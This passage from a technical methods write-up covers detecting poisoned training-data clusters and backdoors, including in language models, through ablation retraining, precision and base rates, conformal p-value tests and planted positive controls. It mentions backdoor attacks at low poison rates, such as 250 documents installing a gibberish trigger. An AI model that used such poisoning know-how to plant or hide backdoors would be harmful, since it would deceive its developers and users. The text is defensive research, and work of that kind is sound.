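If the phrase does change the model's behaviour, the searcher can train one model without the cluster and another without the same number of randomly chosen examples. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) uses an equally large random deletion as the comparison for image generators. Repeating the training also matters because results vary between runs. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts, such as that an Italian cheese comes from Canada, then removed the ten most influential examples for each entity and retrained, averaging the results over five runs. Removing examples chosen by data attribution reduced false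 answers more than removing those chosen by simpler methods.

If the behaviour disappears when the cluster is removed but survives the random deletion, the cluster was necessary for it. If the behaviour remains after the cluster is removed, the cluster may still be part of the cause. *Delta-Influence* (2024) cites experiments in which removing a random half of the poison left even simple backdoors in place, and Schoepf (2024), in *Potion*, warns that undiscovered poison can reintroduce the trigger even after full retraining. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the search found 250, the remaining 250 would be enough to install the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied.

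The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The searcher adds the cluster to data they trust, trains on the mixture, and tests for the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, the cluster is enough to teach it, whatever else is in the original collection.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch, but what it tests depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning the suspect model on data without the cluster tests whether it forgets the behaviour, not where the behaviour came from. It is better to fine-tune a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any of the cluster, or to train a small model from scratch, although a small model may not learn everything a large one does.

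### Base rates

A filter that scores examples one at a time can have low error rates and still return mostly harmless examples. Suppose a collection of a million contains 250 poisoned documents, and a filter has a recall of 90%, meaning that it finds 225 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the 999,750 harmless documents, that adds about 1,000 false alarms. It flags about 1,225 documents in total, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned, is 18%. The false-positive rate has a large effect on precision:

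| False-positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 96% |

Published detectors are often worse than the first row. *RPP* (2026) compares detectors on ten backdoor attacks, and eight of the detectors had false-positive rates between 1.7% and 32.3%. In one of the best results, activation clustering found 97.8% of the poisoned data from a simple attack and flagged 2.8% of the clean data. At those rates, a search of a million documents would return 245 poisoned documents and about 28,000 harmless ones.

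Low precision is acceptable in a first filter. A person can read 1,225 documents, and a spectral search among them would need a ρ of about 19 instead of 400 if the false alarms don't form clusters of their own.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because the filter with 18% precision classifies 99.90% of documents correctly, yet a filter that flags nothing scores higher. The AUROC can also mislead, because it does not depend on how rare the poison is. If scores are roughly normal and the AUROC is 0.99, a cut-off that catches half the poisoned documents also flags about 500 harmless ones, so its precision is only 20%.

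Precision and recall at a cut-off chosen in advance are more informative. If the searcher wants a single number, the pair correlation that Gösgens and Dreveton recommend works well. For one small cluster in a large collection, with every unflagged document treated as its own group, it simplifies to

$$\text{pair correlation}\approx\text{precision}\times\text{recall}$$

This gives 0.17 for the filter above, and 0.62 if its false-positive rate falls to 0.01%.

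### Testing against clean reference data

A searcher with a trusted clean sample can use it to set the cut-off. Each suspect document gets a conformal p-value, which compares its score with those of the reference documents:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of reference documents that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of reference documents}}$$

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to these p-values, keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged documents at or below a chosen level α. The procedure sorts the p-values of all m documents from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most αi/m, and flags the first i documents.

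This takes a lot of clean data. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule of thumb of m/(αk) reference examples, where k is the number of detectable members. For m = 1,000,000 documents, k = 250 and α = 10%, that is 40,000. This many are needed because flagging 250 documents requires p-values of 0.000025 or less, which is about the smallest p-value possible with 40,000 reference documents. A member is detectable only if it scores higher than almost every clean document.

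A random sample of the suspect collection can't replace trusted data. A sample of 40,000 documents would contain about 10 poisoned ones, the same proportion as in the collection, so the poison would no longer look unusual. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that contamination usually makes the test miss outliers rather than raise more false alarms. They suggest having people label the highest-scoring reference examples, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only the confirmed outliers. Removing all the high scorers without checking also discards unusual clean examples, so similar clean examples in the suspect data trigger false alarms.

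*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a test for classifiers that compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on suspect data. For each input, the test calculates a p-value for every label under each model, and a model accepts the labels whose p-values are above a threshold ε. The test flags the input if the two models have no accepted label in common. For example, the clean model might accept only "truck" for a picture with a trigger, while the poisoned model accepts only "deer".

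The guarantee has two parts. If the two datasets are independent and the order of examples within each doesn't matter, the chance of finding no common label is below

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

or 9.75% when ε = 0.05. The second part is that the test detects every effective attack. However, Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack as one where the poisoned model accepts only the attacker's label and the clean model rejects it. By that definition, the two models can't have a label in common. An attack that changes the model's first choice but leaves other labels acceptable may escape.

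They tested the method on new images, 500 clean and 500 with a trigger. GTSRB is a collection of road-sign pictures, the poison rates are shares of the whole training set, and ε is 0.05:

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
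| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The false-positive rates are far below the theoretical limit, but still high for a large collection. A rate of 1.6% means about 16,000 false alarms in a million clean images. A test that raises no false alarms on 500 clean images could still have a true rate of up to 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million. Some detections had nothing to do with poisoning. When both models were trained on clean data, the test still flagged 9.8% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, presumably because the patch itself looks odd.

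The method requires a clean training set, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how large it has to be. It also assumes a fixed list of labels, so it would need adapting for models that generate text.

### Positive controls for an empty search

A search may find nothing because the data contain no cluster, because the cluster is too weak, or because the code has a bug. To tell which, a searcher can plant known clusters, called positive controls, and see whether the search finds them. For example, they could invent 20 triggers, write 250 documents for each, and mix all 5,000 into a collection of a million.

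The controls have to go through the same steps as the real data. Adding artificial vectors to a finished similarity matrix takes seconds but tests only the clustering step. Gradients, losses and activations depend on what the model has learned, so the searcher has to train a model on the planted documents before measuring any of these. The searcher also needs to decide in advance what counts as a find, such as a cluster that contains at least half of a planted set and draws at least half its documents from that set. Anyone judging which clusters look suspicious shouldn't know which ones are controls.

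The search's power is its chance of finding a cluster of a given kind. If it finds all 20 controls, the 95% lower bound on its power is 86%, because a search with 86% power would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it finds only 18, the bound falls to 72%. Raising the bound to 95% would require finding all of 59 controls. The 20 controls share one trained model, so a second training run is needed to show whether the result holds for other seeds.

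The searcher repeats this with controls of several sizes and strengths and plots the share recovered. In the example of a million documents with p = 10,000, the theoretical threshold for the leading eigenvectors is a within-cluster cosine of 0.091 for 100 members, 0.038 for 250 and 0.010 for 1,000. Controls on both sides of these values show where the search really starts to fail. For clusters of 250, the results might look like this:

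| Cosine after training | Controls found | 95% lower bound on power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 0.04 | 11 of 20 | 35% |
| 0.06 | 20 of 20 | 86% |

If the real search finds no cluster, the report should say: "We found no cluster of at least 250 documents with a typical cosine of at least 0.06. With 95% confidence, our search had at least 86% power to find a cluster at those limits." It should also name the similarity measure and the checkpoint. The search could easily have missed a cluster of 250 documents with a typical cosine of 0.03, or one of 100 documents with a typical cosine of 0.06.

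The words "at least" are justified only if larger clusters are easier to find. This isn't always true. Activation clustering missed all of Tamang's poisoned examples once they made up half of a class, so the controls should include some very large clusters.

An empty result is more reassuring when the search has more power. Suppose the searcher initially thought there was a 10% chance that the collection contained a cluster of this kind. An empty search with 86% power lowers that to 1.5%, but one with 35% power lowers it only to 6.7%.

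### Controls that are too easy or too hard

Controls that are easier to find than the real target make the search look more powerful than it is. Fine-tuning a finished model on the planted documents alone saves money but can make the controls too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject carry unusually obvious traces of it, and that mixing in unrelated data greatly reduces those traces. The controls should therefore be spread through ordinary training data, as the real poison would be.

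Privacy research shows how much the choice of controls can matter. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) tested attacks on examples chosen to resemble the most vulnerable ones in a dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks succeeded from 2 to more than 50 times as often on these examples as on a random sample, and the ranking of the defences changed. A privacy audit should look for the worst case, but a search for backdoors would seem more powerful than it is if its controls were unusually easy to detect.

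Controls that are too weak make a good search look poor. At the lowest poison rate on road signs, Esfandiari and colleagues missed 99.7% of triggered images, but there was almost nothing to detect because the backdoor worked only 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% without any poison. The searcher should test whether each planted behaviour works and separately report any that don't. If the concern is an attacker who deliberately makes poisoned examples resemble clean ones, some of the controls should also be made to resemble clean examples.

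Planted controls can also show that a method succeeds for the wrong reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause while training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. Ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, found the responsible steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. On two of three seeds, this matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. A searcher can run the same check by testing whether gradient size or text length alone finds the planted documents. If either finds them as well as the clustering does, the controls don't test whether the search can detect a shared behaviour.
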